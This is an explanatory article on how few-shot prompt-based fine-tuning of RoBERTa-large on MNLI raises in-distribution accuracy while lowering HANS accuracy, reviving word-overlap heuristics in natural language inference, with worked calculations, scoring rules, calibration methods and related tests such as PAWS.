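# How few-shot fine-tuning with cloze prompts brings back word-overlap heuristics in natural language inference

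## The inference task, the HANS test and fine-tuning with a cloze prompt

Fine-tuning means further training a pretrained language model on labelled examples of a task. It can raise the model's accuracy on standard tests of the task while making it rely more on a shortcut. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) found this in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model pretrained to fill in hidden words, to tell whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning on 512 examples per label raised accuracy on ordinary test pairs from 51.1% to 84.3%, but lowered accuracy on HANS, a test designed to expose models that judge by shared words, from 62.6% to 54.8%. Random guessing would score about 33% on the ordinary pairs, which have three possible labels, and 50% on HANS, which has two.

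### Natural language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, contradiction if it must then be false, and neutral otherwise. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained the labels to their annotators with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral with respect to "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". The labels follow an ordinary reader's judgment rather than strict logic. The couch sentence counts as a contradiction only because both sentences are assumed to describe the same photo.

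Those instructions produced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 crowd workers saw captions without the photos and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used much the same procedure in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* to build a more varied corpus, MultiNLI (MNLI). MNLI has about 433,000 pairs, including 392,702 for training, and its premises come from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents and fiction. The labels are balanced because each worker wrote all three hypotheses for a premise.

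However, the procedure does not balance the labels among pairs that share most of their words. Workers who need a false or merely possible sentence usually add new words rather than just rearrange the old ones. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that the MNLI training set has 2,158 entailments whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and 261 such pairs with another label. A model trained on these data can therefore do well on these high-overlap pairs without interpreting either sentence.

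### Three heuristics and a test for them

McCoy and colleagues defined three shortcuts of this kind. In the table below, a supporting pair is one for which the heuristic gives the right label, and a contradicting pair is one for which it gives the wrong label. (A contradicting pair need not have the NLI label "contradiction".)

| Heuristic | Assumption | Supporting pair | Contradicting pair |
|---|---|---|---|
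| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis built from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The managers near the scientist resigned. → The scientist resigned. |
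| Constituent | A premise entails every complete phrase or clause in its parse tree | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The heuristics are nested, because a complete clause of the premise is also an unbroken run of its words, and any such run contains only words from the premise. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore label all six pairs as entailment. A model that follows only the constituent heuristic will do so for the last row, but the heuristic does not apply to the example with the doctors and the lawyer, because "the lawyer visited the doctors" does not appear as a unit in the premise.

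HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, consists entirely of pairs like these. For each of the three heuristics, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates that support it and five that contradict it. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailments. The pair about the managers and the scientist comes from a template with the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". Because the heuristics are nested, the lexical overlap part excludes hypotheses that are an unbroken run of the premise, and the subsequence part excludes those that are a constituent of it, which keeps the three parts distinct.

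Templates help rule out some other explanations for a model's answers. If the test paired the premise "The student read the book" with the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis without using the premise, because books do not read. McCoy and colleagues therefore started from a vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject for every verb and a plausible object for every transitive verb, and checked their additions by hand. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each grammatical pattern the test requires. A model that had seen "believed" only with a noun as its object ("I believed the man") would have little basis for interpreting "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer", where the object is a clause.

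HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it is often unclear whether its non-entailment examples are neutral or contradictions. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests neutral. But someone who says that the judge helped the actor usually implies that the actor did not help the judge, which suggests contradiction.

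In 2019, McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. Three were older designs: Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads the words in sequence; and SPINN, which works from a parse tree. The fourth was BERT, then a state-of-the-art model. The figures are accuracies in percent, and the HANS results are listed in the order lexical overlap, subsequence, constituent.

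| Model | MNLI test set | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

A program that always answered "entailment" would score 100% on one half of HANS and 0% on the other, and all four models come close to that. BERT's errors are highly systematic, yet its six figures average about 55%, close to what a model would score by guessing. HANS results are therefore only informative when the two halves are considered separately.

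BERT's few successes were also uneven. It got 39% of the non-entailments right where the premise joins two nouns with "and", but 0% where the hypothesis swaps subject and object. The likely cause is the training data more than the model's capacity. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some ability to tell a subject from an object. When they added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training set, BERT scored 100% on all six parts. It may have partly memorized the templates, because when they left a few out of the added data, BERT did well on some of the missing ones but got 0% on others, such as entailments with a passive premise.

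The 2019 result still holds for BERT. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT-base on MNLI again and measured about 52% on HANS, compared with about 74% for RoBERTa-base. Despite its higher score, RoBERTa still relied on word overlap. When the researchers had a language model reword pairs to remove the overlap but keep the meaning relation, the probability of "entailment" dropped for both models. HANS is still used to diagnose newer models, such as LLaMA and Qwen in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026).

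People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a subset of HANS in the study by McCoy and colleagues, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. The 76% covers the 95 workers who answered every control question correctly and excludes the 105 who did not. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97% on the HANS subset. Some HANS templates resemble sentences that psychologists have used to mislead readers on purpose. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people in a 2001 experiment said that Jerry had played the violin.

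The crowd workers were about equally accurate on the two halves, with 75% correct on entailments and 77% on non-entailments. Readers who judged by shared words would have got nearly all the entailments right and nearly all the non-entailments wrong. People may fall back on such a heuristic for particular templates, as the violin sentence suggests, but they do not generally read that way. Difficulty alone also cannot explain the models' scores, since a test that was merely hard should have lowered the models' accuracy on both halves.

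### Masked language models and the classifier head

BERT and RoBERTa are masked language models. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018, *BERT*) pretrained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, replaced most of them with a mask token, and trained the network to recover the originals from the context on both sides. This task resembles the cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank exercise from the 1950s.

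The body of the network is a stack of layers that computes a vector for each position in the text, representing the token there in its context. The word-prediction layer, on top of the body, holds one vector for every word in the vocabulary. It compares each of these with the body's vector at the masked position and assigns higher probabilities to words whose vectors match it better.

The standard way to turn such a model into an NLI classifier is classifier-head fine-tuning, which replaces the word-prediction layer with a new layer, the classifier head. The model takes the premise and hypothesis as one input, with a special classification token in front, and that token's final vector, h, goes to the head. The head is a matrix W with one row per label, and the label probabilities are softmax(Wh), where softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. W starts out random,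 so the model's predictions are meaningless before training. Training adjusts W and all the pretrained weights together.

### One pair through the cloze prompt

Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the word-prediction layer and changes the input. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, rewrote each task input as a sentence with one blank and assigned a word to each label. Utama and colleagues used a template from that work for NLI: the premise, a question mark, the blank, a comma and the hypothesis. The label words are Yes for entailment, Maybe for neutral and No for contradiction. The HANS pair about the managers becomes:

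> The managers near the scientist resigned? ____, the scientist resigned.

The right filler is No or Maybe. A model that follows the subsequence heuristic would put Yes.

The network reads the whole line and computes a vector h for the blank. The word-prediction layer has a vector w for each label word, and the score of a word is the dot product of the two, for example s(Yes) = w(Yes) · h. The method ignores the rest of the vocabulary and applies softmax to the three scores:

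p(Yes) = exp s(Yes) / (exp s(Yes) + exp s(Maybe) + exp s(No))

and likewise for the other two words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores are 3 for Yes, 1 for Maybe and 1 for No. The probabilities are then about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Maybe and No both count as non-entailment on HANS, but even together they have only 0.21, so the model's answer is "entailment", and it is wrong.

The calculation so far needs no training on NLI, so a researcher can use it to test the pretrained model as it is, which is the zero-shot setting. The experiment uses HANS pairs only for testing, so the calculation for them always ends here. For a training pair from MNLI, the next step is to compute the loss. Suppose the pair has the same three scores and the label neutral, so the right word is Maybe. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right word, here −ln 0.107, or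 about 2.24. It would be 0 if Maybe had probability 1.

The derivative of this loss with respect to each score is the word's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the right word and 0 for the others. Here the derivatives are about 0.79 for Yes, 0.11 for No and −0.89 for Maybe. A training step changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, so it lowers the score of Yes and raises that of Maybe. It changes the vectors of the label words and, through h, every layer of the body below. Utama and colleagues used a small learning rate of 0.00001 and eight examples per step.

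Classifier-head fine-tuning and prompt-based fine-tuning both update all the pretrained weights in the model's body. Classifier-head fine-tuning adds a randomly initialized output layer, while prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the pretrained one, which already contains what the model learned about the words Yes, Maybe and No from billions of words of text.

### Reusing the word-prediction layer

Schick and Schütze argued that a few examples often do not determine what the task is. For example, suppose two restaurant reviews, "This was the best pizza I've ever had" and "You can get better sushi for half the price," have different labels. A third review says that the pizza was average and not worth the price. It should get the first label if the task is to sort reviews by dish, and the second if the task is to find reviews that mention prices. The two examples do not show which task is meant,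 but a short description can, and a prompt can give the model that description.

Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, emphasize the number of new parameters more. For RoBERTa-large, a classifier head adds 2,048 parameters with two labels, so 3,072 with the three labels of NLI, and a few dozen examples are very little data to train them on. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no new parameters, and the model still predicts a hidden word, as it did in pretraining.

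The results matched the expectation. With 50 labelled MNLI examples, Schick and Schütze measured 45.6% accuracy for classifier-head fine-tuning and 63.9% for their own method. That gap somewhat overstates the benefit of the prompt, since their method also combined several prompts and used a large set of unlabelled examples. Gao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with RoBERTa-large and K = 16, where K is the number of labelled examples per label. Fine-tuning with a classifier head reached 45.8% on MNLI and 48.4% on SNLI, while fine-tuning with a prompt reached 68.3% and 77.2%. Even without training, the same prompt scored 50.8% on MNLI, higher than the classifier head trained on 48 examples. The prompt's advantage shrinks with more examples. On SNLI, the full method of Gao and colleagues, which also puts solved examples into the prompt, was level with the classifier head at around K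 = 256.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the meaning of the label words. When Gao and colleagues shuffled them on SNLI, so that Maybe stood for entailment, No for neutral and Yes for contradiction, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 60.6%. The words' meaning therefore matters a good deal, but even the shuffled prompt was 12 points more accurate than the classifier head. The format helps even when the words are wrong, perhaps because the model starts from trained vectors instead of random ones.

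Researchers still use the word-prediction layer for classification. *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025) applies this method to ModernBERT, a recent masked language model, and reports that it matches or exceeds classifier heads on a range of tasks, including textual entailment.

All these scores measure in-distribution accuracy, meaning that the test examples come from the same dataset as the training examples. Utama and colleagues wanted to know whether the prompt would also help where the heuristics fail. It seemed possible because pretraining gives a model considerable knowledge of syntax, which models with a classifier head seem to fail to use when two sentences contain the same words, as BERT did with swapped subjects and objects. A method that starts from the model's own word predictions might use more of that knowledge.

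## What the prompted model does on HANS before training

Before any training on NLI, RoBERTa-large scores 62.6% on HANS and 51.1% on MNLI with the Yes/Maybe/No prompt. Utama and colleagues conclude that the zero-shot model relies much less on the lexical overlap heuristic than the fine-tuned one does. If so, fine-tuning destroys something useful the model learned in pretraining. The HANS score does show that the zero-shot model can tell some entailments from non-entailments. It is weaker evidence about the heuristic, because a model can reach the same score whether it answers "entailment" to most pairs or to few.

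### Zero-shot scores of four models

Utama and colleagues point out that the zero-shot model scores higher on HANS than on MNLI. However, the two scores are not directly comparable, since guessing would get 50% on HANS and about 33% on MNLI. RoBERTa-large covers 25% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on HANS, (62.6 − 50) / 50, and 27% on MNLI, (51.1 − 33.3) / 66.7. The zero-shot model is thus about equally weak on both tests. By contrast, in the 2019 tests by McCoy and colleagues, BERT trained on all of MNLI covered 76% of the distance on MNLI and only 10% on HANS.

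The table gives the zero-shot accuracy of four models in percent, with the share of the distance from chance in the last two columns.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | Share, MNLI | Share, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 51.1 | 62.6 | 27 | 25 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2 | 58.1 | 22 | 16 |
| BERT-large | 45.3 | 55.4 | 18 | 11 |
| BERT-base | 43.5 | 55.9 | 15 | 12 |

Most of the evidence for zero-shot ability on HANS comes from the two RoBERTa models. Both BERT models are fairly close to chance, and the larger one does no better than the smaller one. The half-point difference between them probably means little, because the 30,000 test pairs come from 30 templates and a model tends to treat pairs from the same template alike. Random error would be only about 0.3 points if the pairs were independent, so the actual error is probably larger.

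For RoBERTa-large, the result depends little on the wording of the prompt. Utama and colleagues also tried three templates, each with its own label words, that Gao and colleagues had found by automatic search.

| Template | Label words (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| premise? ____, hypothesis | Yes, Maybe, No | 51.1 | 62.6 |
| premise. ____, you are right, hypothesis | Fine, Plus, Otherwise | 46.3 | 62.0 |
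| premise. ____, you're right, hypothesis | There, Plus, Otherwise | 49.9 | 61.3 |
| premise. ____! hypothesis | Meaning, Plus, Otherwise | 44.5 | 61.7 |

HANS accuracy varies by 1.3 points across the four prompts and MNLI accuracy by 6.6, probably partly because confusing neutral with contradiction lowers accuracy on MNLI but not on HANS, where both count as non-entailment. The agreement on HANS is reassuring because the words Fine, There and Meaning have little in common with Yes. But the four results are not independent. Two of the templates are nearly identical, and the automatic search used labelled examples to choose the templates and words for three of the prompts, so those three are not strictly zero-shot.

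### What an average of 62.6% allows

Before fine-tuning, prompted RoBERTa-large does not consistently follow the lexical overlap heuristic, which would make it get every non-entailment in HANS wrong. It gets at least 25.2% of them right. HANS has equal numbers of entailments and non-entailments, so an overall accuracy of 62.6% means that the accuracies on the two halves add up to 125.2%, and accuracy on the entailments cannot exceed 100%. After prompt-based fine-tuning on just 16 MNLI examples per label, the model's accuracy on non-entailments falls to 7.4%, according to *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022). BERT averaged only 12% on them after training on MNLI.

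Overall accuracy also shows how well the model separates entailments from non-entailments. Let e be the share of entailments that it labels "entailment", and f the share of non-entailments that it wrongly labels "entailment". Accuracy is (e + 1 − f) / 2, so an accuracy of 0.626 means that e − f is 0.252. The model therefore labels pairs "entailment" about 25 percentage points more often when the hypothesis follows from the premise than when it does not. For a model that ignores the input, e − f is zero, whether it always gives the same label or picks one at random.

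But models with the same e − f can differ in how often they answer "entailment" overall. A model with e = 95% and f = 70% would score 62.5% and call most high-overlap pairs entailments, as the heuristic predicts. A model with e = 35% and f = 10% would get the same score but rarely call them entailments.

Utama and colleagues show the split only in a plot, without exact values. They report in the text that fine-tuning raises accuracy on the entailments and lowers it on the non-entailments, and that the lexical overlap part of HANS has the highest zero-shot accuracy of the three. This is plausible because the hypothesis repeats a run of the premise word for word only in the other two parts. People who answer a question with "yes" often repeat its words, so a repeated clause may make Yes a natural filler whatever the rest of the premise means.

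Even an exact split would not fully measure the heuristic, which concerns the effect of shared words, because the sentences in every HANS pair share their words. A model that rarely answers Yes would do well on the non-entailments even if shared words made Yes more likely. Isolating the effect would require comparing high-overlap pairs with low-overlap pairs that have the same meaning relation. Ravuru and Srivastava did this for trained models by rewording the pairs, but Utama and colleagues did not do it for the zero-shot model.

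Before fine-tuning, the model's ability extends beyond the HANS templates. With the same prompt, RoBERTa-large scores 64.7% on the Scramble Test, which uses comparisons such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man". In Utama and colleagues' examples, the hypothesis either repeats the premise, which is an entailment, or swaps the man and the woman, which is a contradiction. The smaller models again do worse, with BERT-base scoring 49.9%.

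### Two rules for turning three words into two answers

How often the model answers "entailment" also depends on the scoring rule, because the prompt has three label words and HANS has only two labels. McCoy and colleagues took the most probable of the three labels and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Utama and colleagues instead added the probabilities of Maybe and No to get the probability of non-entailment. They attributed this rule to McCoy and colleagues, who had mentioned it only as an alternative.

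Suppose the untrained model assigns probabilities of 0.40 to Yes, 0.35 to Maybe and 0.25 to No. The top-label rule gives "entailment" because Yes is the most probable word. The summing rule gives "non-entailment" because Maybe and No add up to 0.60. Only the summing rule is correct for the pair about the managers and the scientist, whereas only the top-label rule would be correct for a true entailment.

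The summing rule sets a higher decision threshold for "entailment" than the top-label rule. It requires Yes to have more than half of the probability, whereas a little over a third can be enough under the top-label rule. The rules disagree only when Yes is the most probable word but has less than half of the probability, and the summing rule then gives "non-entailment". If Maybe and No have equal scores, for example, the score of Yes must exceed theirs by more than ln 2 (about 0.69) under the summing rule, but by any amount under the top-label rule.

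Compared with the top-label rule, the summing rule can therefore only raise accuracy on non-entailments and lower it on entailments. Its effect on overall accuracy depends on which kind of pair is more common among those whose answer changes.

The choice of rule hardly matters for trained models. McCoy and colleagues found little difference between the rules because their models almost always gave one label more than 50% of the probability, and in that case the rules must agree. If that label is entailment, it outweighs the other two combined. Otherwise, entailment is neither the top label nor above one half. McCoy and colleagues also merged neutral and contradiction before training, so that the model learned only two labels, but BERT still got only 4%, 2% and 20% of the non-entailments right in the three parts of HANS.

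The two scoring rules can give different results for an untrained prompt. Training on NLI examples pushes the probability of the right label word towards 1, but pretraining does not teach the model to strongly favor one of three particular words. In an extreme case, a model might get no information from the sentence pair and give each word about a third of the probability, with small random differences. Under the top-label rule, it answers "entailment" about a third of the time, so it gets 33% of the entailments and 67% of the non-entailments right. Under the summing rule, it answers "entailment" only if the probability of Yes reaches one half, which almost never happens, so it gets close to 0% of the entailments and 100% of the non-entailments right. Overall accuracy is 50% under both rules, but the summing rule makes this model look unaffected by the overlap heuristic.

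This indifference cannot explain the 62.6%, since it would produce only 50%. It could explain part of the high accuracy on non-entailments and, if fine-tuning simply makes the model more confident in Yes, part of the later fall. Utama and colleagues do not report zero-shot results under the top-label rule, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Label-word bias and calibration

Before fine-tuning, the model may also give some label words higher probability whatever the input. Masked language models learn how common words are as well as what they mean, so the model may rate Yes above Maybe partly because Yes is more common. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, give this bias as one reason prompts with the same meaning can differ markedly in accuracy.

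One way to measure the bias is to give the model an input without content. In *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, He, Long and Roy (2024) had GPT-4 write strings such as "A message without purpose." They put these into prompts and recorded the probabilities RoBERTa gave to the label words. An unbiased model would give all the labels the same probability on average, but RoBERTa gave some clearly higher probabilities than others.

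He et al. then trained the model to respond more evenly to the empty inputs. They updated only the constants added in the network's layers, about 0.1% of its parameters. For zero-shot use they stopped after a single batch, because further calibration soon lowered accuracy. Average zero-shot accuracy on eight datasets rose from 44% to 54%, and on one set of tweets it rose from 20% to 52%. When they followed calibration with prompt-based fine-tuning, the average gain was only about 2 points, presumably because fine-tuning corrects much of the bias anyway. None of the eight is an NLI dataset, so the gain on HANS could be quite different.

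Other methods leave the model unchanged and correct its output. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) put random words from the dataset into the prompt and average the resulting label probabilities. They then divide the probabilities for each real input by these averages. For the pair with Yes 0.40, Maybe 0.35 and No 0.25, the corrected answer depends on what the averages are. If random words give Yes 0.50, Maybe 0.20 and No 0.30, the ratios are 0.80, 1.75 and 0.83. Rescaled to sum to 1, they give Maybe 52%, so the answer is "non-entailment" under both scoring rules. If random words instead give Yes 0.20, Maybe 0.50 and No 0.30, the ratios are 2.00, 0.70 and 0.83. Yes then has 57%, and the answer is "entailment" under both rules.

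The label bias measured with random words depends on where the words come from. Fei and colleagues tested GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on a dataset for detecting hate speech. GPT-J showed no bias between the labels "neutral" and "hate" when given random English words, but it put 95% of the probability on "hate" when given random words from the dataset. Calibrating with words from the dataset reduced this bias and also improved RoBERTa's zero-shot accuracy.

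On HANS, a researcher would also have to decide whether the random premise and hypothesis should share words. If they share none, calibration removes only the general preference for a label word. If they share as many as real HANS pairs do, it also removes any extra push towards Yes from the overlap, which is the heuristic itself. Comparing the label probabilities for the two kinds of random pair would give a simple estimate of the heuristic's strength before fine-tuning, although the model may respond differently to scrambled words than to real sentences.

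Liusie and colleagues reweight the label probabilities, without using empty inputs, so that every class is equally likely over the unlabelled data as a whole. A similar approach for the two classes of HANS could set the threshold so that the model answers "entailment" to half of the pairs. Accuracy would then be the same on the entailed and non-entailed halves, so the overall score would also be the score on each half.

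Utama and colleagues used the label probabilities without calibration. A better threshold might raise the zero-shot score above 62.6%, which would mean that the pretrained model separates the two kinds of pair better than it appears to from that score.

### Biased answers in a much larger model

Such biases had a large effect on the HANS results of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from 2021. Unlike RoBERTa, it predicts the next word of a text. Its developers turned each HANS pair into a question with the possible answers True and False, and compared the probabilities of the two words. They also tested the model with demonstrations, which are solved examples in the prompt that do not change the model's weights. Accuracy was 51.6% without demonstrations, 60.0% with one, and 73.2% with several. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 54.8% without demonstrations and about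 50% with them.

The developers found that, without demonstrations, the large model assigned True and False a combined probability of only 70% on average. Two demonstrations raised this to 100%. The model also strongly preferred one of the two answers regardless of the pair, and the demonstrations reduced that preference. The calculation for the cloze prompt compares only Yes, Maybe and No, so it would not show probability that goes to other words. But a general preference for one answer can distort its results in the same way.

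The labels of the demonstrations also affected the answers. Accuracy was 70.2% with two demonstrations and rose to 73% when both were entailments. Demonstrations with one label make the model give that label more often, so the gain suggests that it had been answering "non-entailment" too often. With more demonstrations and a shifted decision threshold, accuracy reached 78.6%. The weights never changed, so the model clearly did not score 51.6% because it lacked the relevant knowledge of syntax. Bias toward one label may not explain the whole difference, since demonstrations also help show what the task is. The developers normally took the demonstrations from different templates than the test pair, so they did not simply give away the answers.

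The developers also published results for each template, with 32 demonstrations and a correction for the model's bias. Averaged over the five templates in each group, the accuracies in percent are:

| Part of HANS | Entailments | Non-entailments |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 64 | 98 |
| Subsequence | 84 | 61 |
| Constituent | 76 | 70 |

The prompted model correctly classified 97.5% of the pairs with swapped subject and object, while BERT scored 0% on them after training on MNLI. In the lexical overlap part, the prompted model's errors were the opposite of what the heuristic predicts. It rejected many true entailments, and was right on only 46% of pairs like "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" and "The secretaries saw the actors". In the subsequence part it still leaned towards entailment, and was right on only 26% of pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned"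 and "The managers heard the secretary". Moving a single threshold for the whole test cannot correct both errors, because one requires more "entailment" answers and the other requires fewer.

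## How HANS accuracy changes as labelled examples are added

Utama and colleagues fine-tuned prompted RoBERTa-large on MNLI training sets with K = 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 examples per label. MNLI has three labels, so the smallest set has 48 sentence pairs and the largest has 1,536, or 0.4% of the full training set. Because results from so few examples can depend heavily on which ones are chosen, the team drew five random samples of each size, fine-tuned a separate model on each, and reported the median. All runs used the same settings, with inputs of at most 256 tokens. They tested each model on the MNLI development set and on HANS, using the same prompt for both.

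### MNLI accuracy rises and HANS accuracy falls

MNLI accuracy rises from 51.1% before training to 84.3% at K = 512, climbing quickly with the first examples and then levelling off. Gao and colleagues measured 89.8% for RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on all of MNLI, so 84.3% is a good result for so little data. Over the same range, HANS accuracy falls from 62.6% to 54.8%.

On a scale where chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, RoBERTa-large rises from 27% to 76% on MNLI and falls from 25% to 10% on HANS. BERT ended with the same scores on this scale in the 2019 tests by McCoy and colleagues, after training on all of MNLI. RoBERTa-large is a stronger model, and the prompt gave it some ability on HANS from the start, but 1,536 examples were enough to bring it to the same scores.

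Utama and colleagues also report the average of the MNLI and HANS accuracies, which can hide this decline. Fine-tuning raises the average from 56.8% to 69.5% because the gain on MNLI is about four times as large as the loss on HANS.

As K increases, accuracy on HANS rises for the entailments and falls for the non-entailments. The change is largest in the lexical overlap part, where median accuracy reaches 100% on the entailments and drops below 10% on the non-entailments. This part also had the highest zero-shot accuracy, which left the most room for a drop.

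In the subsequence part, the curves are milder. The model started lower here and had less to lose. The constituent part also declines less than the lexical overlap part. But a milder decline does not mean a weaker heuristic at the end. If the lexical overlap part ends at 100% and just under 10%, it averages just under 55%. The whole test averages 54.8%, so the other two parts must together average about 55% as well. (This is only approximate, because medians do not combine exactly.)

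The lower accuracy also does not prove that the model has lost its ability to tell entailments from non-entailments. The gap between its rates of answering "entailment" for the two kinds of pair shrinks from about 25 percentage points before training to about 10 at K = 512. Lowering the decision threshold would shrink the gap too, because the model would then answer "entailment" for nearly all pairs of both kinds. Suppose the untrained model answered "entailment" for 95% of the entailments and 70% of the non-entailments, for an accuracy of 62.5%, and that the strength of its evidence followed a bell curve of the same width in both groups. A lower threshold alone could raise these rates to about 99% and 90%, reducing accuracy to about 55%, without changing how the model ranks the pairs.

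The starting split in that example is invented, and the real one may leave less room for such an explanation. A measure that does not depend on the threshold would help, such as how often a random entailment gets a higher probability of Yes than a random non-entailment, but Utama and colleagues report only accuracy on HANS. Their results do show that the fine-tuned model misclassifies most non-entailments, which is what matters to anyone who uses the model as it is.

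### Other prompts and other pretrained models

The decline does not depend on the words Yes, Maybe and No. Utama and colleagues repeated the experiment with the templates from the automatic search and describe the results as consistent. The table compares accuracy (in percent) for the hand-written prompt and two of the others.

| Label words | MNLI, zero-shot | MNLI, K = 512 | HANS, zero-shot | HANS, K = 512 |
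|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, Maybe, No | 51.1 | 84.3 | 62.6 | 54.8 |
| Fine, Plus, Otherwise | 46.3 | 84.2 | 62.0 | 53.2 |
| There, Plus, Otherwise | 49.9 | 83.9 | 61.3 | 52.7 |

Training shrinks the largest gap in MNLI accuracy between the three prompts from 4.8 points to 0.4, so their wording hardly matters there. Their losses on HANS are also similar, at 7.8, 8.8 and 8.6 points. The hand-written prompt keeps slightly more of its accuracy, perhaps because Yes and No are natural answers to the question, but a difference of about two points could also come from the choice of training samples.

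The size of the drop in HANS accuracy is a poor way to compare how strongly different pretrained models adopt the heuristic, because the models start from different zero-shot scores. A model that follows the heuristic completely scores 50% on HANS, the same as chance. Falling from the zero-shot score to 50% would be a drop of 12.6 points for RoBERTa-large, 8.1 for RoBERTa-base, 5.9 for BERT-base and 5.4 for BERT-large. Either BERT model could therefore fall to chance and still show a smaller drop than the 7.8 points that RoBERTa-large lost.

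BERT also gains less from the prompt than RoBERTa does. With K = 16 on SNLI, Gao and colleagues measured 59.2% accuracy for BERT-large with a prompt and 51.4% with a classifier head, a gain of about 8 points. The gain for RoBERTa-large was about 29 points.

### Swapped questions and comparisons

HANS pairs come from only 30 templates, so the result may not hold on other tests. Utama and colleagues also ran the experiment on two more datasets, each with its own test of word order.

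One of them is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled as duplicates or not. QQP has much the same gap as MNLI. Around 1,000 of its pairs contain the same words in a different order, and only 20% of those differ in meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built a test called *PAWS* to fill this gap. Their program swapped words or names of the same type within a real question, turning "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" A language model filtered out unnatural results, and annotators corrected or rejected the rest. Five raters then judged whether each pair had the same meaning, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed.

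Swapping words does not always change the meaning. Asking about driving rules "in Georgia versus Mississippi" is the same as asking about them "in Mississippi versus Georgia", so this pair counts as a duplicate. In the Quora part of PAWS, 31.3% of the pairs are paraphrases, so calling every pair a paraphrase would score 31.3%. BERT trained on QQP did little better, scoring 33.5%, though it scored 90.5% on QQP itself. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT reached 85.0% on PAWS with no loss of accuracy on QQP. As with HANS, the model could learn the distinction when the training data included examples that required it.

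Utama and colleagues used F1 instead of accuracy for these questions. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of pairs labelled duplicates that are duplicates) and recall (the share of duplicates that the model finds). The single figures in the study appear to be averages of the F1 scores for duplicates and non-duplicates. The prompted model's F1 on PAWS fell from 51.8 before training to 29.6 after training on 512 QQP examples per label.

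If the figures are such averages, labelling every PAWS pair a duplicate would score about 24, and the fine-tuned model is not far above that. But random guessing would score about 48, so the model showed little ability before fine-tuning either. The PAWS result is good evidence that fine-tuning teaches the model to rely on shared words, but much weaker evidence that it destroys an earlier skill.

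The test for SNLI, the other dataset, is the Scramble Test. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, wrote its pairs so that a model could not find the label from the individual words alone. Utama and colleagues used the 14,670 pairs in which the premise is a comparison, such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man", and the hypothesis either repeats it or swaps the two things compared. Half of the pairs are entailments and half are contradictions, so a model that ignores word order can score no more than 50%.

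InferSent, a model from 2017, scored 84.8% on SNLI but 50.4% on these comparisons, and labelled most of them as entailments. Its training data contained few examples to counter this tendency. Dasgupta and colleagues found that only 8.5% of the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the most word overlap were contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs.

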